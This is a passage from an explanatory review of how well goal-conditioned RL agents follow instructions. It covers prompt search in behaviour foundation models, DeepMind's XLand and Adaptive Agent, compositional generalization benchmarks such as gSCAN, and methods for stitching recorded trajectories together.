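where the maximum is over all allowed z. The search did not change how the policy responds to any z. If someone had entered z₁ before the search began, the agent would have behaved in exactly the same way. The better policy was therefore already in the family, and the calculation had missed it. The left side of the formula is the shortfall that the search uncovered, and the right side is the whole shortfall, which may be larger. Fine-tuning the hide-and-seek agents could not separate old skills from new ones in this way, because it changed the weights.

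However, calling a skill "already in the family" means little if the input can carry enough information to specify the skill itself. A computer can run any chess program, but nobody would say that it could play chess before someone wrote one. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) shows that this is a practical concern. The researchers kept a robot policy fixed and used ten demonstrations to train a soft prompt, a set of input vectors that need not correspond to any words. The policy opened a drawer in 30.0% of attempts without the soft prompt and 21.7% with it. According to the paper, the prompt replaced a competent behaviour with one overfitted to the ten demonstrations. A trained input can therefore add information from its own training as well as select a behaviour the policy already has.

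The search by Sikchi and colleagues had much less room to encode a new skill in z. For the simpler bodies, z has only 50 or 100 components, whereas the policy has millions of weights. The search also kept z on the sphere from which training draws its random values, so every candidate was a prompt for which training could have optimised the policy. LoLA usually ended fairly close to z₀ as well. The few minutes of experience are therefore much more likely to have selected an existing skill than to have encoded a new one.

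### Whether the search knew more than the prompt

Another objection is that the search receives information about the task that was not in the prompt. It uses rewards collected while the agent acts, in situations that may be missing from the stored data. If the original request left out something essential, we can hardly say that the agent had the right skill and ignored the request.

The original request does contain a lot of information, though, because the calculation needs a reward for every situation in a sizeable sample. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* that labelling these can take considerable effort. The usual name for the approach, "zero-shot reinforcement learning", can therefore mislead. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it does not mean succeeding at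 a new task on the first attempt with no data about it. The objection is strong when the reward is known only through a user's reactions, because the agent then has to act to find out what the task is, as Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) explain in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*.

In the experiments by Sikchi and colleagues, the reward was available from the start, so they could test how much of the gain depended on new experience. In a separate experiment on three of the simpler bodies, they kept the policy fixed and searched for z using only recorded data. The search found better values than z₀, even when they replaced the true reward with the model's own approximation of it, which z₀ entirely determines. For two of the models, searching with this approximation gave a gain of about 10–15%. Missing information about the task cannot explain that gain,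 so π_z₀ must have been poorly trained for its own z, while another policy in the family happened to do better. Using the true reward helped more, and searching with new experience was best overall, so the objection is right about some of the gain.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) found better prompts without any new experience in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*. The usual calculation amounts to a least-squares fit, which chooses z to minimise the total squared error between the true reward and the approximation. Most stored situations are usually unimportant for the task, but their combined error can dominate this total.

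Suppose a model describes 1,000 stored situations with two features, and approximates the reward by multiplying the features by z:

| Number of situations | Features | True reward | Least squares, z ≈ (−0.07, 0.19) | Alternative, z = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.07 | 1 |
| 90 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 900 | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.19 | −1 |

The least-squares fit is close for the 900 ordinary situations but ranks the ten best ones last, so it selects a policy that avoids them. The alternative has a much larger total error but ranks the ten best situations first. Tu and colleagues propose BLS, which starts from the least-squares answer and adjusts z so that high-reward situations score above the rest, while a penalty keeps the approximation from moving too far. This takes about a second on a graphics card.

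Tu and colleagues compared the methods on nine maze and object-handling tasks in which only reaching the goal earns a reward. Averaged over five kinds of model, BLS raised the success rate from 28.7% to 35.1%. The largest differences appeared when they varied the number of dimensions, d, for one maze. At d = 500, the same trained policy succeeded in 9.2% of attempts with the usual calculation and 79.6% with BLS.

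On the nine tasks, LoLA and ReLA scored 27.7% and 20.8% after 20 episodes each, lower than the z they started from. A short search gets little feedback when rewards are this rare. Its failure is therefore poor evidence that the family contains no better policies, since BLS found better ones in the same families.

BLS also beat the usual calculation on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks, using a model trained by Meta Motivo's method. Its gains were generally smaller where rewards are frequent, as they are on these tasks, so BLS probably can't account for all of LoLA's 40% gain. BLS has a setting that should be low when rewards are rare and high when they are frequent. Choosing it well takes a little knowledge about the kind of task, but far less than 20 episodes of practice would provide.

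Another method that needs no new rewards from the environment had mixed results. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) choose z partly by estimating which recorded situations the resulting policy would visit. This raised the average reward from 592.5 to 627.2 on 16 tasks with simpler bodies. When Tu and colleagues tried the method on their nine tasks, it scored 40.2%, compared with 40.8% for the usual calculation.

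### What the training data leave out

A search can find only policies that training produced, and the training data largely determine which policies those can be. If a dataset contains few examples of a kind of action, the model's estimates of where that action leads are unreliable. Each π_z takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it favours actions whose values are overestimated, and training doesn't correct an overestimate that no recorded step contradicts. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) shows this in a maze, where the predicted values rose as the datasets became smaller and less varied, while the policies did badly. For these policies, a high F(s, a, z) · z is therefore weak evidence that the agent can do the task, and a tester has to run the policy to find out.

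Meta Motivo gathered its own experience in the simulator, which reduces this problem. Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained a version only on recorded experience, all 30 million steps collected by an agent like Meta Motivo, and it did substantially worse. The motion-capture clips still restrict what the agent learns. The researchers had removed clips in which people handle objects, and the agent senses only its own body, so no z will make it find a box and pick it up.

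The limit is harder to locate for movements that are merely unusual in the clips. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the agent struggles with tasks on the ground, and they attribute this to the distance between such tasks and the motion-capture data. But crawling was one of the two tasks on which BLS improved the humanoid's performance most. So at least some of the trouble with crawling came from the choice of z, and the agent could already crawl better than it did with its usual prompt.

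## XLand: agents given goals as logical formulas

In XLand, a simulated 3D playground that DeepMind built in 2021, the agent's goal is a logical formula. Unlike a vector z, the formula is something a person can understand by reading it, and a program can check at every step whether it is satisfied. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on hundreds of thousands of XLand games and tested them on games they had never played. The agents scored well on most of these, but it is harder to tell how much their behavior depended on the goal.

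### What a goal looks like

XLand's goals use four relations: near, see, on and hold. "Near" means within a metre, and "on" means touching a floor of a certain colour. The relations connect the agent, an opponent, nine objects (cubes, spheres and pyramids in black, purple and yellow) and five colours of floor, which gives 212 basic statements. A goal can require a statement to be true or false, and can join statements with "and" and "or". One of the paper's examples has two options:

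Option 1: hold(me, purple sphere) and near(me, yellow sphere)

Option 2: near(me, yellow sphere) and see(me, opponent) and not hold(opponent, yellow sphere)

An agent satisfies the first option by standing by the yellow sphere while holding the purple one, whatever the opponent is doing. With empty hands, it can satisfy the second by standing in the same place and looking at the opponent, but only until the opponent picks up the yellow sphere. The reward for each step is 1 if every statement in at least one option is true, and 0 otherwise. The total reward for an episode is therefore the number of steps, out of 900 (two minutes of play), during which the goal holds. There are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals with three options of three statements each.

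The network in XLand agents receives the goal as two tables of numbers, although DeepMind's summary for general readers, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), describes it as text. One table identifies the statements, and the other has a 1 where a statement must be true, a −1 where it must be false and a 0 where it doesn't matter. These agents therefore never have to deal with unfamiliar wording.

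One part of the network stores a memory of what the agent has seen, without access to the goal. A later part uses the goal to select what is relevant from that memory. It also estimates how much reward the agent would get by pursuing each option alone, and the agent switches to an option that looks better than its current course. The policy doesn't receive the reward as input, so the agent can tell whether it has succeeded only by comparing its observations with the goal.

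### How the training program picks tasks

A task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. A program generates each world by fitting together floor tiles and ramps, then scatters objects and players over it. The game gives each of two or three players a goal that the others can't see. Random goal formulas almost never produce a fully competitive game, so the program edits them step by step until the players' goals conflict as much as the researchers want. The first co-players either stand still or act at random, and the best agent from each new generation joins the pool of co-players.

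Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. Before training on a task, the program therefore runs ten episodes with the agent and ten with a control policy that acts at random. It keeps the task only if all of these are true:

- The agent rarely gets a high score.
- The agent usually beats the control by some margin.
- The control does badly.

Several agents train at once, each with its own thresholds for these checks. When one agent is clearly better than another, its weights and thresholds replace the weaker agent's, with small random changes to the thresholds. In one comparison, removing this task selection lowered performance by about 65%.

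The third check removes goals that an agent can satisfy by acting randomly, so an agent gains less by ignoring its goal. But random actions are a weak control. A trained agent given a different goal would be a stricter one, because it would show how often a capable agent satisfies the goal being checked without being told to.

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents. Each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. To encourage exploration, they rewarded agents in the first two generations for achieving their goal, then undoing it, then achieving it again. From the third generation on, they used the normal reward. According to DeepMind, each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. At 900 steps per two minutes, 200 billion steps is about 845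 years of play.

### Scores on held-out games

The main test had 1,678 world-game pairs, each played with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. Training excluded any world or game that was in the test, as well as games that differed from a test game only in the colours of the objects.

Raw scores on such tasks are not comparable. An agent that starts next to the object it needs can collect almost 900 points, while a perfect player may get only 50 if the object is far away and an opponent wants it too. Nobody knows the best possible score for each task, so Stooke and colleagues used the best result they could get from their own agents:

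normalized score = agent's score / score of the best mixture of trained agents

They then ranked the tasks by this score and reported the lower half of the ranking, so that high scores on some games could not hide low scores on others. The final agent's median was 112%, and its 10th percentile was 82%, meaning that it reached at least 82% of the reference score on about nine tasks in ten. A score of 100% means that the agent did as well as the team's reference agents, not that it played perfectly or as well as a person.

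The agent got at least one point on 95% of the tasks. The researchers examined the rest and found that a person couldn't have scored on them either, usually because the goal required an uncooperative opponent to hold something or stand on a particular floor. However, an agent can get a point from one lucky step out of 900. The second-generation agent already scored on 91% of tasks, although its 10th-percentile score was only 23%.

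The test held out games, and a game is a set of goals, one for each player. The agent's own goal could therefore be one it had often received in training, when the opponent had a different goal. For example, the full game of hide-and-seek never came up in training, but the agents did play with the goal see(me, opponent) against opponents that were not trying to hide. In hide-and-seek, the agent therefore had a familiar goal in an unfamiliar situation. To test compositional generalization, the researchers would have had to hold out the formulas themselves, as experiments with recombined words do.

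### The 42 hand-written tasks

Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag, king of the hill and both roles in hide-and-seek. The final agent averaged 585 out of a possible 900 points and scored at least once on 36 of the tasks. Of the six where it never scored, three required it to get another player to a certain place, two required it to use objects to reach a higher floor or cross a wide gap, and one had a cube that it could see but not walk straight to.

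The researchers report that on the gap tasks, agents fell into the chasm and could not get out. No training world had such a trap, and the researchers suggest that the agents assumed they couldn't get stuck. Agents also failed when they had to build several ramps in a row. In another task, the co-player was programmed to follow the agent, so the agent only had to walk to the target floor to bring the co-player there. The agent failed because it never tested how the co-player would react.

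The 36 successes are weak evidence that the agent follows its goal. One of them is Stay Where You Spawn, which rewards the agent for remaining where it is, so an agent that does nothing gets the full reward. A better test is a pair of tasks that differ only in whether the goal is a black cube or a yellow one. In both, the agent sees one cube on each side and has to choose a path that takes both out of sight. Counting how often the agent reached the black cube under each goal would give the instruction effect. But the published table records only that the agent scored at least once on each task, and an agent that picked a path at random would pass both.

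Hide-and-seek gives a similar contrast. The final agent follows its opponent closely when its goal is to see them, but when its goal is not to be seen, it moves away, often up a ramp and round to the far side of a platform. The same network produces both behaviours, which would be hard to explain if the goal had no effect. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents also played both sides with one network, but they had no goal input that a user could change.

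### Changing the goal halfway through

The experiment that comes closest to measuring the instruction effect used 500 held-out tasks with the simplest kind of goal, a single statement. Stooke and colleagues gave the agent one goal for the first third of a longer episode and then replaced it with another. They compared its score after the change with that of an agent whose memory they wiped at the same moment, as if a new episode had begun. The two scores were almost the same, although no agent had experienced a change of goal during training.

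The agent evidently did not get stuck on its first goal. The researchers think the network's design may be responsible, since its memory is independent of the goal. But an agent that ignored both goals would also score the same before and after a change. The researchers' comparison with random actions helps only a little, because a skilled agent with fixed habits could beat random actions on many simple goals. They already had most of what they needed to rule out that the agent ignored both goals. It spent the first third of each episode in the same world with a different goal, and they could have counted how often it satisfied the second goal during that time, but they chose to ignore its performance there.

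### Behaviours that no formula asked for

The agents did several things that look like deliberate problem-solving. In one task, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one, but not near each other. A row with the purple cube in the middle works. The agent repeatedly pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them. After about 50 seconds it happened on a correct arrangement, looked at it, and left the cubes alone.

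The goal didn't tell the agent to experiment, and the agent may shuffle cubes the same way whenever it can't work out how to reach a goal. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this is a general fallback. It may also be a habit left over from the first two generations, which earned rewards for repeatedly changing whether the goal was true. Stopping is better evidence that the agent is following its goal, because it must use the goal to recognise the right arrangement. The researchers could also tell from the network's internal activity whether the goal was currently true, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. To check the behaviour, they could have given the agent the same cubes with a different goal and counted how often it still stopped at this arrangement.

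In another task, a purple pyramid was on a higher floor with no ramp leading to it, which never happened in training. The agent walked around, then threw objects about until a flat slab landed with one end on the upper floor. It froze the slab in place with a gadget, climbed up and reached the pyramid. The researchers suggest that the agent threw objects either because it was looking for a hidden ramp or because it moves things around when it doesn't know what to do. Freezing the slab and climbing it look more purposeful. A fair test of whether they were would put the pyramid on the lower floor and check whether the agent still builds ramps.

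Building a ramp is also a spontaneous skill in a stricter sense, because a user can ask the agent to be near the pyramid but not to lean a slab against a ledge. XLand's formulas describe results, not methods, and none of the 212 statements mentions a slab. The skill is not reliable either. DeepMind shows the agents reaching the pyramid in several ways, but in the table of hand-written tasks, the agent never scored on a climbing task with a very similar description. The two tasks may have different layouts.

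To look for apparent cooperation, the researchers saved 13 copies of the agent at different points in training and had every pair play 1,000 episodes of each game. In one game, the first player could put either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while the second wanted the yellow sphere on a grey floor. Copies from later in training chose the purple sphere more often, which avoided a conflict, even though this did not necessarily earn them more reward. In a version of Chicken, where both players lose out if both try to dominate, later copies also cooperated more when playing themselves, but were more likely to dominate when playing very early copies.

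These results can't show cooperation on command, because both choices satisfied the goal. The formula "purple or yellow sphere on the orange floor" leaves the choice to the agent's behavioural prior, which training changed. To measure the effect of the instruction, a tester could remove the purple option from the goal and see whether the agent pursues the yellow sphere despite the conflict.

In one case the goal did seem to direct the choice. An agent with three options for meeting its goal was carrying a black pyramid towards an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. Another option was to put the pyramid near that sphere. The network's estimate for this option rose sharply, and the agent changed course. This is only one episode, and nobody repeated it with the option removed, but the estimates fit what the agent did.

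DeepMind cautions that intentions are hard to pinpoint in this environment and that the behaviours in such episodes often appear accidental, though they occur consistently.

### Thirty minutes of further training

Stooke and colleagues then trained the final agent for another 100 million steps on each of several hand-written tasks. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum. Agents that started from random weights and trained for just as long averaged 9% and scored nothing on most tasks. The final agent also learned to lead the co-player that follows it to the target floor, a task on which it had never scored before.

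The 100 million steps took about 30 minutes on DeepMind's hardware but amount to about 154 days of play. The result was much better than OpenAI's when it fine-tuned its hide-and-seek agents to build shelters, probably in part because XLand's new tasks came from the same family as the old ones and used the same kind of goal. As in that experiment, the scores after training don't show how much of the skill the agent had beforehand, so the 39% is a better measure of what it could do when first asked.

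### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes the next XLand agent, which learns during the test itself. The new version of XLand adds rules that transform objects. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. The environment can hide all or part of a rule from the agent, which then has to discover it by experiment.

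The Adaptive Agent, or AdA, gets several trials at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets after every trial, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can use what it found out earlier. Its weights stay fixed during testing. In training it had one to six trials per task. It did better when it used the early trials to gather information, so it learned through reinforcement learning to explore first and then exploit what it had found. On held-out tasks written by hand, it improved about as fast as trained human players.

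Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA receives its previous reward as an input, along with the goal. This is reasonable for an agent meant to learn from experience, but it means that its successes have to be interpreted differently.

### Why a first success is better evidence than a fifth

Suppose the goal is to hold a specific one of nine objects, and an agent ignores the goal. The agent tries one new object per trial until it gets a reward, then picks up the same object in every later trial. Its chance of success on trial n is n/9, so it succeeds 11% of the time on the first trial and 56% of the time on the fifth. If it has time to try three objects per trial, it succeeds 33% of the time on the first trial and every time from the third onwards. By the fifth trial, it does as well as an agent that understood the goal from the start.

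To measure the instruction effect in an agent that learns from its reward, a tester has to change the goal but keep the reward the same. On the first trial, before any reward has arrived, the agent can identify the right object only from its goal. By the fifth trial, an agent that ignores its goal would pick up the right object even when told to hold a different one, so the effect would be zero. The 2021 agent could not learn the right object from reward because it never received its reward. It could arrange cubes by trial and error, but it needed the goal to determine when to stop.

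A failure on the first trial can be misleading too. Suppose the purple cube appears only when the agent brings the yellow sphere to the black cube, and that rule is hidden from the agent. Even an agent that fully understands "hold the purple cube" cannot know what to do. Its improvement over the next few trials shows that it is learning how the world works, which is a useful ability in itself.

A tester could separate the two kinds of learning by changing the goal after four trials while keeping the world and its rules the same. An agent that has learned the rules and reads its goal should pursue the new goal immediately, whereas an agent that has only learned which action is rewarded will repeat that action. A failure would be ambiguous, because the switch would be unfamiliar to an agent that had always kept one goal for all its trials. But if the agent reached the new goal before receiving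 any reward for it, it could not have learned what to do from that reward.

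## New combinations of familiar commands

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) tested compositional generalization with pairs of verbs and nouns in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*. They taught an agent to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them, then told it to lift the others. XLand's held-out games did not test compositional generalization.

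### Verbs and objects that never occurred together

The agent sees a simulated 3D room in first person and has 26 actions for moving, looking around and handling objects. Each episode starts with two objects in the room. "Find a helicopter" means going within two metres of the helicopter and looking at it for five steps without lifting it. "Lift a helicopter" means holding it more than half a metre up for two seconds. The agent earns a reward for carrying out the command with the right object, and the episode ends without a reward if it chooses the wrong one.

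The agent practised finding more than 40 objects and lifting about 30 of them. When Hill and colleagues told it to lift the other 12, it succeeded almost every time. In a second version, the agent had lifted those 12 objects in training, but only when the command gave their colour, as in "lift a green object". When told to lift them by name, it was again almost perfect.

These scores don't quite prove that the agent used the verb. If a "find" episode ends as soon as the agent has found the object, an agent could pass both kinds of episode by always walking up to the named object, looking at it for a moment, and then lifting it.

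The next experiment is harder to pass that way. Hill and colleagues put a bed, a tray and three small objects in the room. They trained the agent to put about 20 objects on the bed or the tray, and only to lift ten others. When told to put one of those ten on the bed or the tray, it chose the right object and the right surface more than 90% of the time. Choosing both at random would be right about one time in six. Hill and colleagues point out that handling objects is much easier in their simulator than in reality, because the movement for lifting an object does not depend on its shape.

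### How the training world affected the scores

The same agent did badly with the word "not". Hill and colleagues trained it on every object with commands such as "find a box", but on only some objects with commands such as "find something that is not a box". Each room had two objects, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Objects used with "not" in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with "not" and other objects |
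|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With six training objects, the agent was more likely to go to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five objects and had not learned what "not" means in general. Generalizing the "put" command also seems to depend on the variety of objects in training. In a simpler version of the putting task, an agent trained to put only three objects on the bed was 63% accurate with seven others.

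Hill and colleagues built this simpler version to compare the 3D room with a flat grid. In the grid, the agent sees everything from above, picks up an object by walking onto its square, and puts it down by walking to the bed. Agents in both worlds got 99% right in training, but the grid agent got only 40% right on the seven held-out objects. When the researchers made the view follow the agent and keep it at the centre, accuracy rose to 60%, close to the 3D result.

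The moving view also hid part of the room, which might have forced the agent to remember more. But when Hill and colleagues enlarged the view so that it always showed the whole room, accuracy was still 64%. They conclude that the view helps because it stays fixed relative to the agent. An object one step to the left then looks the same wherever the agent is standing, so the agent can reuse what it learned elsewhere in the room.

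Being able to move around also helps. An agent that could walk and look around got every test episode right on commands with new pairs of colour and shape, such as "find a red ball". A network with the same design that had to choose the left or right object from a single image got 80% right. Instructions may matter less than one would expect. In one grid task, an agent without instructions could discover which kind of object earned a reward by picking one up. In episodes where its first pick was correct, it eventually handled new pairs of colour and shape about as well as an agent that was told the target.

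### gSCAN: many kinds of new combination

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, which tests more kinds of combination in a two-dimensional world. The world is a grid, usually six cells by six, containing circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. A command might be "walk to the small red circle" or "pull the square while spinning". The agent receives the command and a list of what is in each cell, and outputs a complete sequence of steps: walk, push, pull, stay, turn left or turn right. It learns from more than 300,000 commands paired with correct sequences. An answer is correct only if the whole sequence is right.

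Some words change every part of the sequence. To walk "cautiously", the agent must look left and right before each step, and to walk "while spinning", it must turn all the way round before each step. The meaning of other words depends on the scene, since a circle that is small in one grid may be the largest in the next. Objects of the two largest sizes are heavy, so the agent has to push or pull them twice to move them one cell.

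Ruis and colleagues tested a standard network of the time. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) later tested a transformer in which the part that processes the command and the part that processes the grid exchange information. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct sequences for each network, rounded to whole numbers.

| What training left out | Ruis and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
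|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random test commands) | 98% | 100% |
| Calling a yellow square "yellow" | 55% | 100% |
| Any red square as the target | 24% | 99% |
| Any target to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
| Calling a circle of size 2 "small" | 35% | 99% |
| Pushing a square of size 3 | 93% | 100% |
| All but one example of "cautiously" | 0% | 0% |
| "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 23% | 22% |
| Sequences of more than 15 steps | 2% | not tested |

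The first network passed only one of the tests that involved a real gap in training, which was pushing squares of size 3. It had pulled such squares in training and pushed other heavy objects, so it could work out that these squares need two pushes per cell. It scored 55% on yellow squares, but this is an average over three training runs with very different results. On the "small" test, it seems to have ignored size. When the command also gave the colour, the grid contained two circles of that colour, and the network was right 53% of the time.

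The second network solved nearly all the tests that depend on identifying the right object, even though the world was still a flat grid seen from above. This qualifies the findings of Hill and colleagues. A rich 3D world can help an agent generalise, but a better network can achieve much of the same generalisation without one. These results depended on the two-way link between command and grid. Without it, the score fell to 31% for yellow squares, 32% for red squares and 43% for "small".

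That link did not help with every kind of combination. Qiu and colleagues added commands that locate one object relative to another, such as "a blue square north of a red circle". Training had left out targets south-west of the other object. On these, the full network scored 50% and the version without the link scored 87%. The researchers think the full network had fitted too closely to the relations in its training data. Its score on most of the original tests also dropped sharply when it was trained on less than about 40% of the 360,000 examples.

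Three of the original tests remained unsolved: the new direction, "cautiously", and pulling while spinning. More examples of "cautiously" hardly helped the first network, which was right less than 5% of the time even with 50. A network by Ruis and Lake (2022) did well on both tests with adverbs, according to *Improved Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* (2023). This network has separate modules for perceiving the scene, navigating, interacting with objects and transforming the action sequence, and each module learns from its own correct outputs. The designers therefore have to know in advance how to divide the task into parts. On the other tests, the modular network did about as well as the first network or slightly better.

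Later work, such as *Syntax-Guided Transformers* (2023), has also used the grammar of the command to guide a transformer. Other work has made the commands harder. The ReaSCAN benchmark keeps gSCAN's grid but adds relative clauses to the commands, and *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (2022) compares the two benchmarks.

### Joining two recorded runs

The parts of a task can also be stretches of a route. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. Their simplest example has five places, labelled A to E here. A is below B, C is above it, D is to its left and E is to its right. One player always goes up, from A to B to C, and the other always goes right, from D to B to E. A user then tells an agent at A to go to E.

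Both steps of the route are in the recordings. Suppose developers train a policy on these runs by behavioural cloning with hindsight relabelling, so that each step gets a later place in the same run as its goal. This produces six training examples:

| Place | Goal | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | up |
| A | C | up |
| B | C | up |
| D | B | right |
| D | E | right |
| B | E | right |

No example combines A with E, and more runs by the same two players would not add one. A network can therefore fit the data perfectly and still do anything when told to go from A to E. In the recordings, the correct action at A is always "up", and the correct action for goal E is always "right". These two patterns conflict for this command, and nothing in training determines which one the network follows.

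Ghugare and colleagues trained ten copies of a transformer policy on a five-place world of this kind. Three reached the goal, having learned to go up from the starting place whatever the goal was. The other seven had learned to go right for that goal wherever they were. When the researchers varied the recorded behaviour so that the correct first action depended on the goal, all ten copies failed. The three successes are therefore not evidence of instruction following, because the instruction effect at the starting place was zero.

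Even a policy with no goal input would reach E from A in about half of its attempts. It would always go up from A, and at B it would go right half the time, as the recorded players did. The behaviour occurs spontaneously, but training never connects it to the command.

### How value learning finds the route

Behavioural cloning treats the recorded action as the right answer, so it can only use goals that the run went on to reach. Value learning, which Andrychowicz and colleagues combined with relabelling, can estimate the value of an action for any goal. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for arriving at its goal and 0 otherwise, with a discount of 0.9 per step. The second player's run shows that going right from B leads to E:

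Q(B, right, E) = 1

The first player's run shows that going up from A leads to B. With E as the goal, the value of that step comes from the best action at B:

Q(A, up, E) = 0 + 0.9 × max Q(B, a′, E) = 0.9

The agent can find a route that nobody took, because the first run supplied the step and the second supplied the value. Calculating the value of one situation from the stored values of the next is called dynamic programming. For this to work, the training program has to pair the step from A with the goal E, which it can do by drawing some goals at random from all the recordings.

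Ghugare and colleagues found a way to give behavioural cloning the missing example. Their training program first sorts all recorded situations into groups of similar ones. For half of the training examples, it then replaces the goal in three steps:

1. It looks up the group of the original goal. For the example "at A, goal B, go up", this is the group that contains B.
2. It picks a random situation from that group, which may come from another run, such as the second player's visit to B.
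3. It takes a later situation from that other run as the new goal. This gives "at A, goal E, go up".

The tests used a rolling ball and a simulated ant-like robot, in three mazes each. Each recorded run stayed within one of several slightly overlapping regions, and the test goals were in a different region from the starting point. Adding the new examples raised the success rate of a simple policy network on five of the six tasks. Across ten environments, some with image input, the largest gain was a factor of 2.5. Neither ten times as much ordinary data nor extra layers helped the transformer much.

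The method needs a way to tell which situations are close together. Two points on either side of a thin wall may have nearly the same coordinates, and if the program groups them together, it can create examples with a wrong action. Ghugare and colleagues also found that in a widely used set of maze tests, most start-goal pairs already occurred in the training data, so earlier good scores on those tests are weak evidence of stitching.

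*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) also uses only supervised learning. Its method estimates the probability of reaching the goal and trains the policy to maximise that probability, without dynamic programming.

### When runs only nearly meet

The two runs in the example pass through exactly the same place. This almost never happens in most tasks, so joining runs depends on the network treating similar situations alike. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* with agents that carry boxes around a grid. In training, the agent moved boxes from one quarter of the grid to a neighbouring quarter. In the test, it had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do in two familiar stages.

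An agent that learned values by dynamic programming succeeded almost every time with one box but never with four. The safe method is to move all the boxes to a neighbouring quarter and then move them all again. The agent sometimes took one box straight on towards the final quarter, which left the boxes in an arrangement it had never seen.

A second test avoided such arrangements. Some of the boxes were already on their targets in training, but none were in the test. Several methods that learn values only from what followed in the same run, without dynamic programming, also did well on this test. Larger networks narrowed the gap between training and test for both kinds of method. Extra layers did not help the transformer, but the settings were very different. The transformer copied actions from fixed recordings, while these agents learned values and collected 500 million steps of their own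 experience.

### Temporal representation alignment

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Representation Alignment*, help a cloned policy join runs by changing how it represents its goals. One network turns the current situation s into a list of numbers φ(s), and another turns a goal g into a list ψ(g). Along with behavioural cloning, the networks practise picking out, from a batch of candidates, the situation that came later in the same run. Training increases

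exp(φ(s) · ψ(s⁺)) / Σ exp(φ(s) · ψ(s′))

where s⁺ is the later situation and the sum runs over all candidates s′ in the batch. A third network represents the written instruction, and training moves its output close to ψ of the situation in which the recorded task ended.

In the example with five places, B comes before E in one of the runs, so training makes ψ(E) similar to φ(B). It also makes ψ(B) similar to φ(B), so ψ(B) and ψ(E) end up similar. The policy has learned to go up from A when its goal is B. When its goal is E, it gets a similar input and is likely to go up as well. Once it reaches B, it has a recorded example of how to get to E.

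Myers and colleagues trained a robot arm policy on more than 50,000 recorded runs of simple tasks, then gave it written instructions that required several of those tasks. They compared it with four other policies.

| Kind of task | With temporal alignment | Best of the other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Several similar steps, in any order | 88.9% | 30.0% |
| Several food items into or onto a container | 83.3% | 43.3% |
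| Steps that depend on one another, such as opening a drawer and taking something out | 60.0% | 33.3% |

One of the other policies was the same model without temporal alignment. It failed every attempt at the six tasks in the last two rows, so alignment made a difference on those tasks. On single-step tasks, which were not new combinations, the policy with alignment had no statistically significant advantage. All of these results come from only a few attempts per task.

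A robot that kept moving food into a bowl until none was left would pass some of these tests. That behavior can't explain the robot's 70% success rate on "corn on plate then sushi in pot", where each object had to go to a different place. Asking for only one of several food items would show how closely the robot follows the wording of the other commands.

In simulation the gains were smaller and less consistent. Alignment beat ordinary behavioural cloning on four of five tasks that required stitching, for example by 60.7% to 45.5% in a medium-sized maze. It did worse on the fifth, which involved moving a ball, at 17.0% against 24.5%. Myers and colleagues also prove that for tasks up to twice as long as the recorded ones, the average squared error in each part of an action rises by at most 0.25. This bound is too loose to be reassuring, because each part ranges from 0 to 1 and a policy that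 always output 0.5 would never have a squared error above 0.25.

### Misunderstanding a command or failing to carry it out

In gSCAN, an agent may produce a wrong sequence because it chose the wrong object or because it could not produce the correct steps. Ruis and colleagues checked which cell their network weighted most while producing its answer. When the network failed with yellow squares, that cell contained the target in fewer than 1% of cases, and when it failed with "small" circles, in 4%. In these cases the network had evidently not worked out which object the command meant. With targets to the south-west, it gave the most weight to the target's cell, but usually went all the way west or all the way south without making the second turn.

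Such weights are indirect evidence, because a network can give weight to a cell without using it much. The agent's final position is easier to interpret. Qiu and colleagues found that their network finished in exactly the right cell for 98% of commands with "cautiously", and for 88% of commands to pull something while spinning. It never finished in the right cell for targets to the south-west, though it reached the right row or column in 78% of those cases.

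Reaching the right cell shows that the agent understood the noun, but not necessarily "cautiously". Deleting that word from the command would show whether it affects the sequence of actions at all, and after a single example it may well not. In contrast, the agent had ample practice with more than 66,000 training examples of spinning and more than 68,000 of pulling, but it still could not combine the two.

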